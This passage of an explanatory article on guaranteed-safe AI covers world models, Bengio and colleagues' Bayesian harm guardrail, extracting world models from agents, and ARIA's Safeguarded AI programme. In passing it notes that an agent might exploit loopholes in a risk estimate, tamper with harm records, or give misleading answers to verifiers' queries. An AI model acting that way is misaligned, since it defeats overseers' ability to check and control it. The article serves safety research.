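To close this gap, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs that people can read. Software can check these programs for basic faults, such as probabilities that don't add up to 1, but checking whether a program describes the world correctly is harder. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that existing measures often compare a model with a reference model, which doesn't exist for many real situations.

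### The argument from chess

The best argument for relying on a model is that it may be much simpler than the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are less complex than a policy that plays well.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a chess program can't lose within the next ten moves. The developer could ask strong players to attack the program and correct every weakness they find, but any weaknesses they missed would remain. Or the developer could train a model of the rules, measure its accuracy on a large sample of positions, and prove that, according to this model, no sequence of legal replies beats the program within ten moves.

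The model is also more reliable in unfamiliar positions. The policy may play badly in a position unlike any in its training, but the rules are the same there, and a bishop still moves diagonally. An opponent who searches for positions where the policy plays badly is therefore much less likely to find one where the model is wrong about the rules.

High measured accuracy still doesn't establish M. A model trained on ordinary chess games might miss *en passant*, a rare pawn capture. Its average error would be tiny, but a proof based on it could omit the one reply that wins the game. P is hard to prove even when the rules are simple. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so an opponent has about 35¹⁰, or almost 3 quadrillion, possible sequences of ten replies.

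A model of the rules of chess allows every legal move by the opponent, so a proof has to cover them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, using a set of possible behaviours instead of a prediction. But no rulebook limits what people do outside chess. If the set included everything a person might do after reading a chatbot's advice, the verifier could probably approve almost no advice, just as no braking policy can be proved safe if the road might have no grip.

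Dalrymple and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether the model or the policy is easier to make interpretable, and that the answer differs between domains. Chess is a favourable case because people invented its rules and wrote them down.

### The dispute over real-world models

Critics of the proposal accept that a proof about an accurate model would be valuable, but doubt that anyone can build such a model. They point out that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. For example, engineers can prove that a spacecraft's software is free of certain bugs, but this doesn't prove that the spacecraft will land safely.

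Supporters reply that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as what really happens is always among the possibilities it allows. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The braking vehicle's range of 4 to 6 m/s² works the same way. This is correct in principle, but someone still has to establish that the range is wide enough, and even for the vehicle that required an assumption that data could not confirm.

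The disagreement is clearest in biology. Critics argue that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires a simulation of the human body, along with measurements of its starting state that nobody can make. Supporters would check only whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect a person, and nobody has to simulate the illness. Supporters acknowledge that this check would block some useful gene therapies. It would also pass a virus that destroys crops, because it covers only human infection.

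Dalrymple and colleagues give three responses to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the model can include its own uncertainty. The guarantee then becomes a probability, which shrinks with each further step, as explained in the section on model error. To limit the number of steps, they suggest approving a system for a fixed period and shutting it down unless the verifier approves it again.

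Second, they argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI system only has to be right about the plan it carries out, whereas the verifier has to be right about every plan it approves. An accurate model inside the AI system would also be of little use if the verifier couldn't extract it.

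Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. But making assumptions explicit doesn't strengthen the resulting guarantee, and critics object mainly to the promise of strong guarantees.

Supporters also concede that the approach suits well-understood domains, such as power grids and supply chains, and not chatbots. Critics find this inconsistent, because supporters say guarantees are needed for powerful AI systems that could manipulate people, but argue that guarantees are feasible by pointing to domains where human psychology hardly matters. Supporters respond that guarantees for infrastructure would still reduce the damage a dangerous AI system could do. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but protecting infrastructure is a more modest aim than guaranteeing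 the safety of the AI system itself.

### Bounding harm over many models

If several models fit the data, a verifier has to decide how cautious to be. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one of the models, which they call theories, is right, but that it is unknown which. The highest risk predicted by any theory cannot be an underestimate, because it is at least as high as the right theory's prediction, whereas the average may be too low. But some theory will usually predict disaster, so the method has to ignore theories that have become too implausible.

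Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as data arrive. The method then takes the following steps.

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability, with the highest first.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it.
3. For a proposed action, take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.
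4. Block the action if this probability is above a chosen limit.

Suppose the braking vehicle plans to start braking 15 m from the wall at 12 m/s, and there are four theories about the road.

| Deceleration | Posterior | Share of combined posterior | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60% | 100% | 12 m |
| 5 m/s² | 30% | 33% | 14.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8% | 8.2% | 18 m |
| 2 m/s² | 2% | 2% | 36 m |

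The vehicle crashes under the last two theories, so the average risk is 10%. With α = 0.04, the method drops only the last theory. A crash is certain under the third theory, so the method blocks the plan.

Let *p* be the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the method never underestimates the true probability of harm for any action. If the four theories about the road had equal priors, this would hold with probability at least 1 − 0.04/0.25, or 84%.

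The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data. The inverse of its posterior therefore doesn't rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ*p*. When this holds, the true theory always passes the test in step 2, because the posteriors sum to 1, and the method always considers that theory's prediction of harm.

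The theorem allows dependent observations, which suits an agent whose actions change what it sees, but the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. If the road is icy and no theory includes ice, the guarantee doesn't apply. Longer lists also make the method more cautious. With 1,024 theories given equal priors, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, so the method keeps theories that the data have made very unlikely.

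Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations, a single cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, is eventually enough. They don't show how many observations this takes.

The records of harm can also be wrong. One theory might describe when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. The two fit the data equally well until the recording system fails, so earlier observations can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the method will very probably keep both. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the method can then block the first attempt to tamper.

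Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten possible actions. Each action has a random selection of ten features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The agent must infer this list from the rewards it receives, which vary randomly around the average. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps with each version of the guardrail.

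With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With an α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' predictions, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

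A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a large overall risk, as it did for shields. A guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

The game has only 1,024 theories, so a computer can calculate every posterior exactly. For a general AI system, Bengio and colleagues expect to use a neural network to estimate the posteriors. They list the network's errors as an open problem because an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate, which would be another case of model exploitation.

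### Agents without a separate world model

Many AI systems use a single network to turn instructions and observations into actions, so they have no separate world model *g* for a verifier to work with. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable policy still determines a world model, which anyone who can query the policy can extract.

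The setting is an MDP with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. The agent receives goals, each of which is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. Its failure rate is at most *q* if, for each of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − *q*) times that of the best possible policy.

The extraction method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot grasps a cup with unknown probability *T*. The questioner tells it to turn left if it will aim for at most *k* successes in 100 attempts, or right if it will aim for more than *k*. A capable robot picks the more likely result. If it turns right when *k* is 69 and left when *k* is 70, *T* is about 0.7. The questioner needs only the robot's first move, so the robot doesn't have to make the 100 attempts.

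Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *T̂* satisfies

|*T̂* − *T*| ≤ √[2*T*(1 − *T*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *q*))].

With 101 sub-goals and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for an event with a 50% probability. For an event with a 1% probability, the error can be 1.5 points, which is more than the probability. Under this bound, estimating a one-in-a-million risk with an error no larger than the risk takes about 2.2 million sub-goals. Safety often depends on rare transitions, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge a capable agent may not need to learn.

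In principle, the theorem gives a verifier both a model for proving P and an error bound for M. However, it assumes that the agent performs well in the real environment on long sequences of sub-goals. To check this assumption, an engineer would have to test the agent on those sequences and know how well the best possible policy would do. This could easily be harder than checking M directly.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the extracted model to make decisions, or what it would do if nobody gave it a goal. An agent that pursued its own aims, or gave misleading answers to the questions, might not meet the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes reveal no information about transition probabilities.

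The extraction method can still work when the theorem's assumption fails. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but the extracted models had low average errors, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. As with other learned models, a low average error doesn't rule out a large error in a dangerous state.

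*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. For partly random agents, the failure rate has to be below 50% and the error bound is looser.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the assumption itself in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that if a deterministic policy chooses actions from the current state and goal alone and is not optimal, no bound below 100% on its failure rate holds for goals of every length. For example, a policy that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete a sub-goal is only about 0.7% as likely to complete it 500 times in a row.

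Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For example, an agent might understand the login step on a website very well without understanding the rest. Their algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. The algorithm can show where an agent's implicit model is accurate only if the engineer already knows that probability, so it can't replace the measurements that M requires.

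### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas where mistakes are dangerous. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its outputs.

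In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants. The programme would instead build better tools for mathematical modelling and proof, which any AI system could use.

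A new programme thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to these tools. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA says it started there because AI is making cyberattacks easier, results arrive faster in software than in physical systems, and an earlier American programme had shown that verified software could withstand expert attacks, even on a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

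ARIA doesn't say that it changed course because real-world models were too hard to build, and it still plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. But M is easiest to establish for software, because people define what each instruction in a programming language does. The model can therefore be almost exact, though it can still fail at the hardware level. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

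The new thesis is more cautious about modelling subjects such as climate and epidemics, which involves combining many kinds of evidence and can leave some causal links uncertain. Ammann suggests that verification in these cases may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so checking consistency would not establish M.

Ammann also addresses a question critics had raised: how can an outsider know that a proof describes the system in front of them? Supporters had proposed cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, but Ammann says existing methods need further work. As AI finds more of the proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to check.
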